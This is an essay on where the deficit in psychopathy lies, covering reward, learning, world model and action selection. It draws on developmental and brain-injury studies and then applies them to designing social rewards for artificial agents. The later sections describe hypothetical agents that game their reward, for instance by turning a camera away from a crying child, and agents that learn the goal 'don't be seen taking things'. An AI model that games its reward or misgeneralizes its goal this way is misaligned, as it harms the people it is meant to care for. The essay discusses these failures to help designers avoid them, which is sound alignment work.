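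This ambiguity affects much of the evidence on learning from punishment in psychopathy. Pauli and Lockwood suggest that poor reversal learning may also partly reflect difficulty in holding back when a reward is possible. A constant bias toward responding doesn't fit Newman and Kosson's results, because it should also have caused extra errors in the version without rewards. But a bias that appears only when a reward is possible fits them as well as response modulation does. The startle experiments separate these two explanations better, since a tendency to press a button would not explain a weaker blink.

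Pauli and Lockwood knew of no study that had looked for a general bias towards acting in people with antisocial disorders. Such a study would have to control for age, because they report that the bias changes during healthy childhood and adolescence, the years when conduct disorder often begins. Learning rates for punishment also rise during this period, while those for reward stay about the same. If the antisocial group were slightly younger than the controls, immaturity could therefore be mistaken for a deficit.

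### Inhibition and executive function

The ability to stop an action that has already begun also differs from a tendency to start one. Psychologists measure it with the stop-signal task, in which participants press a button as quickly as they can when an arrow appears, but on some trials a tone signals them not to. Suppose the tone comes 200 milliseconds after the arrow, and a person would have pressed at 500. If he needs 250 milliseconds to stop, he has stopped by 450 and doesn't press, but if he needs 350, he presses before he can stop. Because the tone is an instruction rather than a punishment, the time he needs to stop depends little on how much he minds losing.

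Inhibiting responses is one of the executive functions, the abilities that control thought and action, which also include working memory and planning. Reviewers disagree about whether psychopathy impairs executive functions. In 2022, Gillespie and colleagues reviewed research linking psychopathy to difficulty inhibiting responses. *Cognitive neuroscience of human counterfactual reasoning* states instead that adults with psychopathic traits have normal executive functions but weak arousal to unpleasant stimuli and abnormal moral behaviour, possibly made worse by unusual selective attention.

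Some of the disagreement may come from mixing psychopathy with antisocial behaviour in general. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Decision-Making in Offender Populations* covers choices under risk, which depend on more than inhibition. It includes a study by De Brito and colleagues using a gambling task in which people see boxes of two colours, guess which colour hides a token and bet on the guess. Violent offenders made worse decisions than non-offenders, whether or not they had psychopathy. They took longer to decide when the odds were less favourable, so they evidently noticed the risk but did not adjust their behaviour to it. In another study in the review, offenders with antisocial personality disorder also had problems with controlling movement, reversal, working memory and visual perception, a broad set of problems that does not point to a specific failure to stop.

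Poor inhibition might account for the impulsive and antisocial side of psychopathy, but callousness needs another explanation. A man with poor inhibition and a typical reward function would still feel bad after hurting someone, as would the boy who lacked only the reflex to stop when his victim cried.

Several brain and body measures show a similar division. In the amphetamine study by Buckholtz and colleagues, dopamine release was associated specifically with impulsive and antisocial traits. Korponay (2017), in *Striatum Structure and Function in Psychopathy*, found that among 124 male prisoners, a larger striatum was associated with higher total psychopathy scores and with more impulsive, antisocial traits. Earlier studies of striatal volume had conflicting results, perhaps because they recruited different kinds of people or because their participants differed in past drug use. By contrast,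 Burley and colleagues found that in forensic psychiatric patients, a weaker pupil response to negative images and angry faces was associated with Factor 1 of the PCL-R, which covers callousness and manipulation, but not with Factor 2.

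## How a fault in one part affects the others during development

Each boy in the toy example had one fault and was otherwise typical. A real boy born with a fault has to learn what other people feel, which actions bring rewards and what deserves his attention, and the fault affects how he learns all of this. By the age of twenty he may differ from other people in his values, his world model and his habits, even if only his reward function was unusual at birth.

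### Two ways to become inattentive and indifferent

Suppose a boy is born with a weak reaction to other people's feelings. Faces and voices give him little pleasure or discomfort, so he pays less attention to them. He often misses it when someone's expression changes because of something he did, so he learns less about how people react. As an adult he may understand others poorly, or he may understand them well enough but think about their feelings only when he wants something.

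On Blair's account, such a boy also doesn't learn to feel that stealing or hitting is bad. *Moral Thinking and Empathy in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Children and Adolescents* notes that Blair's later work allows for a second cause, difficulty associating these actions with the victim's distress. A fault in either reward or learning could therefore keep a boy from developing this feeling.

The first fault can also be in attention. Suppose a baby is as bothered by other people's distress as any other baby but seldom looks at faces. He rarely sees his mother smile at him or another child's face crumple, so his normal reactions are seldom triggered. Mark Dadds and colleagues proposed that such a child also benefits less from affectionate parents, because he misses much of the affection.

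The formula Q = 1 − 2asw, which combines how well a boy foresees the owner's distress (a), how often he thinks of it (s) and how much weight he gives it (w), shows how these differences could build up. Suppose that s also describes how often he attends to people's feelings in general, and that each year his understanding, a, grows by

0.3 × s × (1 − a)

A boy who always attends therefore closes 30% of the remaining gap every year. The three invented boys in the table all start with a = 0. One is born indifferent (w = 0.25), and he attends to feelings only a quarter of the time (s = 0.25) because they matter little to him. Another is born inattentive (s = 0.25) but cares fully about distress (w = 1). The percentages show how often each boy takes the toy at age ten.

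| Boy | Understanding at ten (a) | Usual situation | Reminded to think about the owner | Told how the owner will feel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.97 | 13% | 13% | 12% |
| Born indifferent | 0.54 | 87% | 81% | 73% |
| Born inattentive | 0.54 | 81% | 46% | 12% |

By ten, the two unusual boys have the same attention and understanding, so testing either would not show which boy was born indifferent. Telling them exactly how the owner will feel still distinguishes them, but only while the inattentive boy cares about those feelings. If years of ignoring other children teach him to give their feelings little weight, his w may also fall to 0.25, and he will then match the indifferent boy in every column. Only a record of his childhood could then show where the difference began.

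Adults with psychopathy usually do well when researchers ask them what others think or feel, so they seem to understand people much better than the invented indifferent boy does. One explanation is that people are also worth studying for selfish reasons. If the indifferent boy spends another half of the time watching others to get what he wants from them, a reaches 0.92 by the age of ten. He still thinks about the owner's distress only a quarter of the time when he has no use for the information. A weak social reward would then mainly affect how he uses his model of other people, and would have much less effect on how good the model is.

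Inattention to faces cannot fully explain callousness either. Children born blind never see a face, yet they are not known for being callous. Voices and touch presumably give them enough information, so a baby who ignores faces would probably have to ignore crying as well to become callous.

### Berg and Byrnes on what comes first

An exchange on the online forum LessWrong in December 2022 concerned the order of events. Cameron Berg, a cognitive scientist who works on AI alignment, had written a post on how to avoid building AI systems with psychopathic traits. He traced the two factors of the PCL-R to separate faults. In his account, callousness and manipulation come mainly from weak automatic perspective-taking, as in the dot task, and antisocial behaviour comes mainly from poor learning from punishment.

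On the first fault, Berg argued that most people automatically represent how their actions affect others. A person for whom this is optional can do it when it helps him manipulate somebody and not do it when it would only get in his way. Berg did not claim that this difference explains all callousness, but he knew of no other single difference that explains as much.

His argument about punishment begins with toddlers, since people are violent more often at two or three than at any later age. Most toddlers find that hitting other children leads to rejection and loneliness, and they gradually stop. A child who learns poorly from such small punishments would keep hitting. Berg added that society teaches most of its rules in the same way, since it jails robbers but doesn't reward people for not robbing. Someone who cannot learn from punishment would fail to learn these rules rather than reject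 them.

Byrnes replied in the comments that both faults might follow from finding different things rewarding or aversive. He objected to the word "deficit" because people with psychopathy might have a few innate settings at unusual levels.

Byrnes suggested that most people get into the habit of considering others because it tends to feel good. Someone who gets no such reward never builds the habit, and decades later an avatar's viewpoint doesn't distract him. This is the sequence in the indifferent boy's case, although Byrnes said he was not claiming it with any confidence. Similarly, a child who doesn't find a punishment such as rejection unpleasant has nothing to learn from it, however well he learns. Berg had allowed for this, writing that people with psychopathy may feel punishments less or learn less from them, and that both are probably true to some degree.

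Berg and Byrnes differed more over why people with psychopathy are antisocial. Berg argued that nothing has taught them to stop. Byrnes thought that low arousal also leaves them bored, and that some are cruel or reckless because it is exciting. He suggested that some participants in Blair's passive avoidance task may likewise have pressed the key partly for the fun of seeing what would happen. Berg also relied heavily on that task, but De Brito and colleagues later found that offenders with psychopathy did no worse on it than other violent offenders.

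Byrnes expected people who find little aversive to do better than everyone else in some games. Suppose a gamble wins 3 points half the time and loses 2 points half the time, for an average gain of 0.5. Someone who feels losses twice as strongly as gains values it at −0.5 and turns it down. Someone who feels losses and gains equally accepts it and ends up with more points. A slow learner who feels losses twice as strongly would have no lasting advantage, because he would eventually learn to turn the gamble down too. A game like this could help separate weak aversion from slow learning if it lasts long enough.

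Byrnes also doubted that deliberate punishment does much to make children considerate. Twin and adoption studies generally find that growing up in the same home makes adults only slightly more alike in personality, even though parents spend years praising and scolding. He predicted that a child with the innate makeup of psychopathy would become psychopathic even in a community that used only rewards.

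This argument is weaker than it looks, because those studies compare homes within the ordinary range and leave out what a child learns from friends or from his own reactions. There is also some evidence that parenting affects callousness in particular. An adoption study by Waller and colleagues, described in *The role of infants' mother-directed gaze, maternal sensitivity, and emotion recognition* (Bedford, Wagner and colleagues, 2017), found more callous-unemotional behaviour in children whose adoptive parents gave them less positive reinforcement. Shared genes cannot explain that link, though parents may also praise a child less because he is cold.

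### Following children from infancy

To find out which comes first, researchers would have to measure several things in the same children from early infancy. A recording of another baby crying is a useful test because babies can hear it without looking at anything. If psychopathy starts with weak social reward, babies who later become callous should react weakly to the recording from the start, but look at faces normally at first and lose interest in them over months or years. If it starts with inattention to faces, they should react normally to the recording but look less at faces from the beginning. Berg's account predicts that, before they become callous, these children will react normally to distress but not automatically take other people's perspectives.

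A weak reaction to distress and a lack of interest in faces might both be present at birth. Researchers could not then use the order in which they appear to tell whether one causes the other, and would need to change one of them. For example, they could encourage babies to look at faces and see whether those babies react more to distress years later.

No study here followed all these measures, but some tested parts of the chain. Bedford and colleagues' 2015 study linked a weak preference for faces at five weeks to callous-unemotional traits at two and a half years. The effect was modest, as babies whose preference was one standard deviation weaker later scored roughly a quarter of a standard deviation higher on these traits. Babies who followed the face more were later less callous, while those who followed the red ball used for comparison more were later more callous by the same amount.

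In separate analyses of girls and boys, the link was significant only in girls. The difference between the sexes was far from significant (p = 0.72), so this doesn't show that the link is absent in boys. But it leaves the finding uncertain for boys, and most research on psychopathy has studied males.

The result is consistent with a sequence of problems that starts with inattention, but a baby might also look less at faces because he already finds them less rewarding. If so, five weeks is too late to observe the first step.

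The 2017 study followed 206 American families for longer. Cameras recorded how much six-month-old babies looked at their mothers during two minutes of play, and the mothers rated their children's callous-unemotional behaviour at age seven. Overall, babies who looked less at their mothers were no more callous at seven (standardized effect −0.04, p = 0.66). Less looking was linked to more callousness only when mothers had responded less sensitively to their babies, so either attention to the mother or sensitive parenting may be enough to protect a child. The 2015 study tested for a similar interaction and found none, so this result needs replication.

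The researchers also tested whether babies who look less at their mothers learn less about emotions and become callous as a result. Children who were worse at recognizing emotions at six were more callous at seven (standardized effect −0.28), even after controlling for callousness at two and a half. But babies who had looked less at their mothers were no worse at recognizing emotions later.

The same data give a rough test of the chain that starts with weak social reward. If that chain is right, callous toddlers should fall behind in recognizing emotions, but callousness at two and a half had almost no relation to recognition at six (−0.05). Both null results are weak evidence, because only about 130 of the children had scores at six or seven, the recognition test had eight photographs, and the toddler measure consisted of five questionnaire items that don't show how much a child minds distress.

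Donohue and colleagues found that infants aged 11 to 20 months who paid less attention to negative faces, especially angry ones, showed less empathy and helped less. The tests included an adult who could not reach a ball and a parent who pretended to hurt a knee. Looking at the eyes mattered more than looking at the face overall, according to *Callous–Unemotional Traits and Their Association with Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, which describes the study. Attention and concern are therefore already linked in the second year of life, though the study cannot show which came first.

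### Prefrontal damage in infancy and in adulthood

Brain injuries offer a different test, because doctors often know when the fault began. Adults with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex often make poor decisions and behave inappropriately, but they can still state social rules and even solve social problems on paper. They had decades to learn these things before the injury.

In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues at the University of Iowa reported on two people whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before they could have learned much. A car had run over one of them at 15 months, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the other at three months. At 20 and 23 they had normal intelligence, but both stole, lied, and assaulted or abused others. Neither showed guilt or remorse. Both came from stable homes and had well-adjusted siblings.

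Unlike people injured as adults, these two also reasoned badly about social problems on paper. They treated moral dilemmas mainly as a question of how to avoid punishment, which is typical of ten-year-olds. They apparently had not learned, or could not retrieve, the knowledge that people injured as adults keep.

In a gambling task with cards, both patients kept choosing decks that paid well at first but lost more in the long run. Healthy people's skin conductance begins to rise before they pick from a risky deck. The patients' did not, although it rose normally at a sudden loud noise. This suggests that unpleasant events still affected them but that they had trouble learning to anticipate them, which is a fault in value and not in the reward function. If so, a fault in value early in life left the world model without knowledge that it would normally have gained.

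The region might also be needed directly for learning social rules, in which case one fault did not lead to another. Both patients had educated parents who spent a lot of time teaching them, but they still didn't learn. That seems to favour a direct role, because teaching should have helped if they had only lacked experience. But a child who doesn't feel bad about breaking rules may not retain lessons about other people.

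Two patients are too few to show what usually happens. The Iowa researchers later reviewed all seven people in their registry with prefrontal damage from before birth up to about age five. Five had serious social problems with broadly normal intelligence, a sixth had wider cognitive problems as well, and the seventh had no significant problem of either kind. Early damage doesn't always produce the pattern, and people who develop normally after an injury may be less likely to end up in such a registry.

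Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014), in *Arrested development*, compared early and adult damage more systematically. Ulu (2014), in *Egocentric, Thief and/or murderer*, gives the size of each group:

- 8 people who had damaged the ventromedial prefrontal cortex by the age of 16
- 9 people with early damage elsewhere in the brain
- 6 people who had damaged the ventromedial prefrontal cortex as adults
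- 12 people without brain damage

The data on the last two groups came from an earlier study. Participants read 50 short scenarios (University of Iowa, *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical*, 2014) and said whether they would do something, such as harm an annoying boss. The people with early ventromedial damage approved of selfish actions that broke a moral rule more often than any other group. Those injured before five approved of them most, followed by those injured at school age. People injured as adults answered much like healthy people.

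The people with early damage usually approved of breaking a minor rule to help others, such as lying to save people from injury. According to the University of Iowa, this suggests that they appreciate other people's welfare but give it too little weight against their own interests. In the toy example, this means w is low but a is not. That doesn't quite fit the two patients from 1999, who also seemed to lack social knowledge, but it might be possible to judge the scenarios without much of it.

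The researchers explain the effect of age with the example of a child who grabs another child's toy. The other child, and perhaps an adult, reacts unhappily, and the prefrontal cortex helps the first child learn from this that such actions are bad. Damage to the prefrontal cortex after he has learned this doesn't erase the lesson.

With groups of eight and six, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is larger than about 1.6 standard deviations. A statistically significant result from groups this small is likely to exaggerate the true difference. The link with age is even less certain because splitting eight people by age leaves only a few in each band. However, *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* mentions two older studies that point in the same direction. In both, people with earlier brain damage had milder cognitive problems but worse social and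 moral reasoning.

These patients provide only indirect evidence about psychopathy. Taber-Thomas and colleagues reanalysed prisoners' answers and found that those with psychopathy also approved of more selfish actions than other prisoners did. But Daniel Tranel, who worked on both Iowa studies, points out that the brains of people with psychopathy usually look normal on a scan. The two patients from 1999 also differed from the typical description of psychopathy. Their aggression was impulsive, and they broke rules in such an obvious, childlike way that they were easy to catch. The injuries show that early problems with value can prevent moral learning, but most cases of psychopathy must have a different cause.

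### Williams syndrome

If attention to people were enough to produce social understanding, unusually sociable children should understand others unusually well. Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, provides a test. People with it are missing a stretch of about 26 genes from one copy of chromosome 7, and most have a mild to moderate intellectual disability. They tend to be talkative, look at faces for a long time and approach strangers eagerly.

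People with Williams syndrome are often poor judges of other people. In 1999 Bellugi and colleagues reported that adults with the syndrome rated unfamiliar faces as more approachable than other people did. Many also find it hard to keep friends, although they badly want them. Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan found in 2000 that children with the syndrome were no better than other children with intellectual disabilities at predicting what someone with a false belief would do. The researchers concluded that reading someone's feelings from the face and reasoning about their beliefs are partly separate abilities.

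The syndrome shows that a strong interest in people does not guarantee a good model of them. The interest may still help. An intellectual disability could limit social reasoning however much practice a child gets, and a child with the same disability but no interest in people might understand them even less.

Enjoying company and caring about other people's distress are different kinds of social reward, though a simple causal chain treats them as one. A child who loves company may or may not be bothered by another child's tears. People with Williams syndrome generally want contact strongly and often show concern too, while people with psychopathic traits may want attention and status without the concern. "Weak social reward" is therefore too vague to be the first step in an explanation of callousness.

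### Autism and social motivation

Researchers have argued over the same two causal chains in autism for longer than in psychopathy. In 1985 Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith told children a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. They then asked where Sally would look for it. Of 20 autistic children, 16 pointed to where the marble really was, while most of the typically developing children and most of those with Down's syndrome answered correctly. Many psychologists concluded that autism begins with a problem in understanding other minds, and that autistic children lack interest in people because people's behaviour makes little sense to them.

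Chevallier and colleagues reversed this order in 2012 with the social motivation theory. They proposed that autistic children find social contact less rewarding from early on, so they attend to it less and get less practice at understanding people. This lack of practice would then lead to poor performance on tasks like Sally and Anne's. They cited evidence that autistic people orient less to faces and care less about their reputation. In a 2011 experiment by Izuma and colleagues, for example, non-autistic adults gave more to charity when someone was watching, but autistic adults did not.

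Critics reply that looking away doesn't show a lack of interest. Jaswal and Akhtar argued in 2019 that autistic people may avoid eye contact because it is uncomfortable or makes it harder to listen, and quoted many who say they want friends. Clements and colleagues' 2018 meta-analysis of brain imaging studies found that autistic people had unusual responses to non-social rewards such as money as well as to social ones. If that is right, the difference may not be specifically social.

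Infant studies have not settled the matter. In 2013 Jones and Klin reported that babies who later received an autism diagnosis looked at eyes about as much as other babies at two months, but less and less over the next four months. This decline from normal attention is roughly what the motivation theory predicts. Defenders of the other view can answer that the early looking is a reflex, and that it fades in these babies because they cannot make sense of what they see.

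The theory also raises a problem for the explanation Byrnes suggested for callousness in psychopathy. Both describe nearly the same chain, in which a child finds people less rewarding and so attends to them and considers them less. Yet autistic people are not typically callous, so either the theory is wrong about autism or the two conditions involve different social rewards. An autistic child might have little wish for company but still hate to see someone hurt, whereas a callous child might enjoy company and not mind seeing someone hurt. A study of infants would have to measure both the wish for company and the response to others' distress, because a baby's interest in faces may reflect the wish for company more than the response to distress.

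### The assumption of residual normality

Psychologists often locate mental abilities by looking for double dissociations. If one patient loses ability A but keeps B, and another shows the reverse, the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms. This reasoning works fairly well for adults who have had a stroke, because their abilities formed before the stroke and it damaged only some of them.

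In 2002 Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith objected to applying the same reasoning to disorders that begin in childhood. It depends on an assumption they called residual normality, that when one part of a developing brain is unusual, the rest still develops normally. They thought this was unlikely to hold in general, because the parts of a young brain shape one another as they develop. They trained artificial neural networks on language tasks such as forming the past tense of English verbs, altering some before training and damaging others afterwards. The two groups did not always make the same errors, because limits present before training affect everything a network learns.

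In 1999 Paterson and colleagues, including Karmiloff-Smith, compared infants and adults with Williams syndrome to those with Down's syndrome. Adults with Williams syndrome had better vocabularies than adults with Down's syndrome but were worse with numbers. Infants with the two syndromes were equally behind in vocabulary, and those with Williams syndrome did better at telling small numbers of objects apart. A psychologist who studied only the adults might wrongly conclude that one syndrome spares language and the other spares number from the start.

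The objection applies to comparisons of psychopathy and autism. Among the young adults Lockwood and colleagues tested, psychopathic traits were associated only with sharing other people's feelings less, and autistic traits only with worse perspective-taking. This is good evidence that the two abilities can vary independently in adults, but much weaker evidence that each group was born with one faulty part and one sound one.

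Among the invented boys, the indifferent one who watches people to get what he wants reaches an understanding of 0.92, while the one born inattentive minds distress fully but reaches only 0.54. Both learn about people by exactly the same rule as a typical boy, even though together they look like a textbook double dissociation between caring and understanding. The inattentive boy understands less because he lacked practice, not because his ability to understand others was faulty. The indifferent boy understands people well because he found a selfish reason to study them, and without it he too would have reached only 0.54.

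Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith did not show that residual normality is always false. Some abilities may develop in much the same way whatever happens to the others, and researchers can check this by testing children at several ages. Until they do so for psychopathy, researchers cannot tell from a test that finds an unusual world model or policy in a forty-year-old prisoner whether he was born with it or it developed because he had cared less about other people for forty years.

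## What a located deficit implies for an artificial social reward

Suppose a household robot that learns from experience takes toys away from children. Unlike a psychologist, its engineer can change one part of the code and run the robot again. If researchers found that psychopathy comes from a fault in one part, whether reward, learning, the world model or action selection, the engineer would know which part of the robot to check first. How much that would help her depends on the part.

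### What each diagnosis would tell a designer

If the fault is in the reward function, the robot's designer should check the code that computes the social reward. Byrnes's account, written as r_social = A × F × V, suggests three possible faults. The social reward term may be missing. Its weight may be too small, which in people would be low arousal (A). Or the robot may class a child as an enemy (a negative F), in which case raising the weight makes the robot crueller.

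A programmer could remove that last danger by making F always positive. Byrnes considered this in 2026, because an artificial agent can stand up to a bully out of sympathy for the victim, without spite. But his circuit works by echoing what other people feel, and an agent without spite might be unable to echo spite in others. He left open whether the agent would need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

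A learning fault points to the update rule. Simple learning programs use a single learning rate α, and in them a punishment works just like a smaller reward. If taking a toy brings −1 and leaving it brings 0, the engineer can add 1 to both rewards and to the starting values, and the robot will make the same choices as before. A difficulty with punishment in particular requires separate learning rates for positive and negative prediction errors, that is, for outcomes better and worse than expected. Suppose taking toys turns out well (+1) half the time and badly (−1) half the time, and the robot corrects 20% of each positive error but only 5% of each negative one. Its estimate settles around 0.6, although the true average is 0, so it takes the toy about 77% of the time instead of 50%. More experience will not correct this bias. A robot that learns slowly in both directions eventually reaches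 the true average, so the gap between the two rates matters more than how high they are.

A fault in the world model points to the robot's training data, its sensors, or how often it uses the model. A robot that learned about distress from recordings of adults may not recognize a crying toddler, and more varied recordings could fix this. If the robot recognizes distress when asked but otherwise ignores faces, the designer has to make it check its model before each action.

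A policy fault points to planning and to the ability to stop. The robot might plan ten steps and carry them all out, even if a child starts crying at the third. Checking the plan again after each step would fix that, and so would a stop signal that overrides the robot's current action.

A repair based on the wrong diagnosis can seem to work. In the formula Q = 1 − 2asw, a robot that takes the owner's distress into account only a quarter of the time (s = 0.25) takes the toy 73% of the time. An engineer who blames the reward function might raise the weight w from 1 to 4. Q falls to −1, the robot takes the toy 12% of the time, and it passes her test. Later she fits a better camera and s rises to 1. The robot now gives everyone's distress four times too much weight. Suppose it finds a toy on the stairs, where moving it is worth 1 and the child's annoyance is only 0.25. It should move the toy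 82% of the time, but it does so only 50% of the time.

### The case for starting with the reward function

Only the first diagnosis, a deficit in reward, might seem to transfer directly from people to machines, because a programmer writes the reward function and the agent learns most of the rest. Byrnes calls the choice of reward function by far the most important point at which programmers can intervene in brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI).

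Ordinary engineering tends to repair faults in a robot's learning, world model and action selection but leave its reward function as it is. This is a better reason to focus on the reward function than the fact that programmers write it, since they also set the learning rate, choose the training data and design the planner. A robot that learns badly, misreads its surroundings or acts rashly will also be bad at cleaning floors, so its developers will notice and fix the problem. A missing social reward doesn't affect how well it cleans. The exception among the other three parts is a good model of other people that the robot uses only when it needs something from them, because such a robot would also do well on ordinary tests.

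The main objection is that a social reward cannot work alone. A sensor can detect that a robot's battery is full, but no sensor measures whether a child is unhappy. *Social drives 1* uses the fear of spiders to explain why a simple detector is not enough. If only the sight of a spider were unpleasant, a person would learn to close his eyes. Similarly, a robot that loses reward only when its camera shows a crying face could learn to turn the camera away. The reward therefore has to depend on what the robot believes about the child, even when she is in another room.

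In 2026 Byrnes listed what an artificial social reward would require. The agent needs concepts that correspond to human emotions, with labels that the reward code can read, and it has to apply these concepts when it notices or thinks about a person. Only then can something like his formula turn them into reward. To get the labelled concepts, he leans towards examining how the trained system works and finding them there, but he has not settled on a method. A designer who accepts that the deficit in psychopathy lies in reward still has to solve a world-model problem before she can write the missing reward term.

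Berg drew his recommendations for AI systems from the other parts. He recommended that engineers train models to predict what both people in general and particular individuals value. These predictions should feed into every decision that could affect someone, and the agent should have no way to skip this step. He also recommended that engineers make sure agents learn well from punishment.

He found the second recommendation harder to apply, because most reinforcement learning programs have one goal and one reward function. He expected that agents with many goals over a long life would develop separate systems for approaching good things and avoiding bad ones, like those the psychologist Jeffrey Gray proposed for the brain. The avoidance system could then fail while the approach system worked normally.

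Berg's first recommendation implicitly includes a social reward. In his example, a person doesn't tell somebody that he has just said something stupid, because hearing it would make him sad and making people sad has low value. The world model predicts the sadness, but something else has to make it a reason not to speak. An agent that always predicted distress but gave it no weight would meet the requirement to predict and still be callous.

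### Agents with and without a social reward

Computer scientists have built agents of roughly this kind. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, took their first task from experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent has food and at each step either eats or passes it to a partner, who can do nothing. An agent with high energy has a 10% chance per step of dropping to low energy, and stays there until it eats. The first agent earns reward by reducing a number D that measures need. In the versions with a social reward,

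D = D_self + 0.5 × D_partner

Yoshida and Man ran each version 20 times. Without the partner's term in its reward, the agent rarely passed food, even when it could see how hungry the partner was. With the term, it shared food and kept both alive. If it had the term but could not see the partner's energy, it passed food indiscriminately and wastefully. An agent with both passed food more selectively, when the partner's energy was low.

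In a harder version, the agent had to carry food along a corridor and infer the partner's state from its "expression", a set of five numbers. It learned to read its own expressions and applied the same reading to the partner. With the social reward and a trained reader, the pair survived for 2,812 steps on average. They survived for 1,182 steps with the same reward and an untrained reader, and for 342 with a trained reader but no social reward. A bad model of the partner therefore removed about two thirds of the gain from the social reward. The figure for the untrained reader is uncertain by about 800 steps either way, and Yoshida and Man could not explain why an untrained reader helped at all.

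Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the experiment with a hand-written program instead of a trained network. The agent plans ahead and considers only its own predicted state, but its distress includes a share of its partner's:

d = d_self + λ × d_other

With λ at 0.95, the agent gave its only item of food to its partner. It ended with an energy of 0.54 instead of 0.79, while the partner ended with 0.44 instead of 0.19. Sanyal then broke the program in two ways. Setting λ to zero stopped the helping, and so did leaving λ unchanged but giving the agent a wrong figure for the partner's energy. The first is a fault in the reward and the second is a fault in the information the reward uses, but both agents ate the food, so an observer could not tell the faults apart from the agents' choices alone.

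The finding that agents without a social reward do not help is less informative than it sounds. In Yoshida and Man's first task, eating is always the best choice for an agent that cares only about itself. Sanyal likewise acknowledges that when λ is zero, the partner's state cannot affect the score. His program is also deterministic, so 64 reruns gave identical results and amount to one observation per condition.

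Yoshida and Man's third task is a better test, because either agent could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. Both would have benefited from helping each other, yet agents without the social reward did not learn to do so in 20 million steps. They might have learned with more training or a better method.

The share of reward that depends on others can also vary. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), a simulated robot shared its world with a cat that was the only source of danger. More selfish robots harmed the cat more often, which made it easier for them to survive. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming the cat. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) combined an empathy term with a penalty for side effects in a world where people were sometimes trapped in vats. With both terms, the agent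 smashed only the vats that had people in them. With the empathy term alone, it could not cope with worlds that contained no people.

All these agents cared about others through a signal that the designer supplied or made easy to decode. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, asked whether agents could do without the usual shortcut of reading each other's rewards. Their agents could see what the others did and what happened to them. Each agent learned to predict its own reward, then used the same predictor to estimate what it would have earned in the others' place.

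In one of the three games, Clean Up, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, which earns the cleaner nothing. Inequality-averse agents, which lose reward for earning less or more than the rest, produced more apples there when they estimated the others' rewards than when they saw the true ones, and the worst-off agent got more than twice as much. In all three games, the best agents with estimated social rewards outperformed purely selfish ones. But in Commons Harvest, where agents must leave some apples so that more will grow, agents with access to true rewards produced the most. The estimates were weakest in that game because a large penalty connected with a beam that agents can fire at each other dominated what the model learned. The extra apples went almost entirely to one agent, so the larger harvest was no fairer.

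Mohamed and colleagues also added a social preference without changing the agent's reward function. Their learning rule strengthens actions partly according to how well things went for others. For plain benevolence, this worked better than putting the preference in the reward, but aversion to inequality worked best in the reward. A lack of concern for others therefore need not be corrected in the same part of the agent where the deficit arose.

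The method assumes that other agents value what the agent itself values. This was true in the main experiments, where every agent had the same reward function, so what an agent would have earned in another's place was a good guide to what the other earned. It would not be true of a household robot that values a full battery and a clean floor, which would judge a child's day by how clean the floor was. *Social drives 1* describes a human version of this mistake, in which a person wants others to have what he would like rather than what they like.

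### How much social reward to add

Even if low arousal causes psychopathy, an engineer can conclude only that something should be turned up. *Reward Function Design* presents human social instincts as proof that some reward functions lead to agents that are not ruthless, but treats the general principle behind them as an open question. Sanyal's results show that the effect of a given weight depends heavily on the task. In his one-step task, the agent starts to share when the weight, λ, reaches about 0.91. In a longer task where energy runs down slowly, 0.25 is enough. When energy runs down faster, no value up to 1 saves the partner in time.

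A stronger social reward is not always better either. In an invented example, seeing a friend suffer lowers a robot's reward by 2 times the weight w for as long as the robot pays attention. Helping takes effort that lowers its reward by 1, and removes 80% of the suffering. Looking away takes effort that lowers its reward by 1.5, and the suffering then no longer affects its reward.

| Weight | Help | Look away | Do nothing | Best for the robot |
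|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −1.1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | do nothing |
| 1 | −1.4 | −1.5 | −2 | help |
| 5 | −3 | −1.5 | −10 | look away |

The robot helps only when the weight is between about 0.6 and 1.25. Above that range, it looks away instead. In the comments on *Social drives 2*, Byrnes compares this to litter in a park. A person may pick up one piece, but will go to another part of the park if someone has emptied a whole dumpster there. To an observer, a robot whose weight is too high looks much like one whose weight is too low, because neither helps. Berg's requirement that the agent can never skip thinking about others addresses this, because a robot that cannot look away also helps at a weight of 5. Either the reward or the rule about attention could fail without the other.

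Restoring a missing reward also may not restore the values it would have produced. For example, a robot that learned without any social reward might expect +1 from taking a toy. If the engineer then adds the full penalty for distress and the robot notices distress every time, it soon takes toys much less often. But a robot that never had a reason to watch faces may notice distress only a quarter of the time, and its rate of taking toys then levels off at 73%. It also has little reason to start watching faces, because noticing distress is now unpleasant.

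A reward that is correct from the start can still lead to the wrong goal. Suppose that during training, the children a robot steals from always find out and cry. The goals "don't upset children" and "don't let children see you take things" then earn the same reward, and the robot may learn either. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Byrnes raises it in the comments on *Reward Function Design*, in reply to the idea of specifying the desired motivation perfectly and using it as the reward. He adds that anyone who could specify it that well might as well put it directly into the planner and skip the reward.

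### Who counts, power, and sympathy without approval

Byrnes spent several months of 2026 studying what would happen if programmers gave a powerful brain-like AGI both sympathy reward and approval reward. He assumes a scenario that he thinks would probably end in human extinction, and looks for plans with some chance of working.

An agent with an artificial social reward could be wrong about who counts as a person. *Social drives 1* lists five ways in which sympathy can fail to arise. The agent may pay no attention to someone, not see him as a person, see him as an enemy, see him as unimportant, or wrongly believe that he is fine. Seeing him as an enemy corresponds to F in the formula, and seeing him as unimportant corresponds to A. The other three failures concern attention or the world model, so even a perfect reward formula would not prevent them. The opposite error is also possible. An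 agent that cared about teddy bears might use resources on them that it could have used on people, and Byrnes gives the real example of Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who tried to help the chatbot LaMDA.

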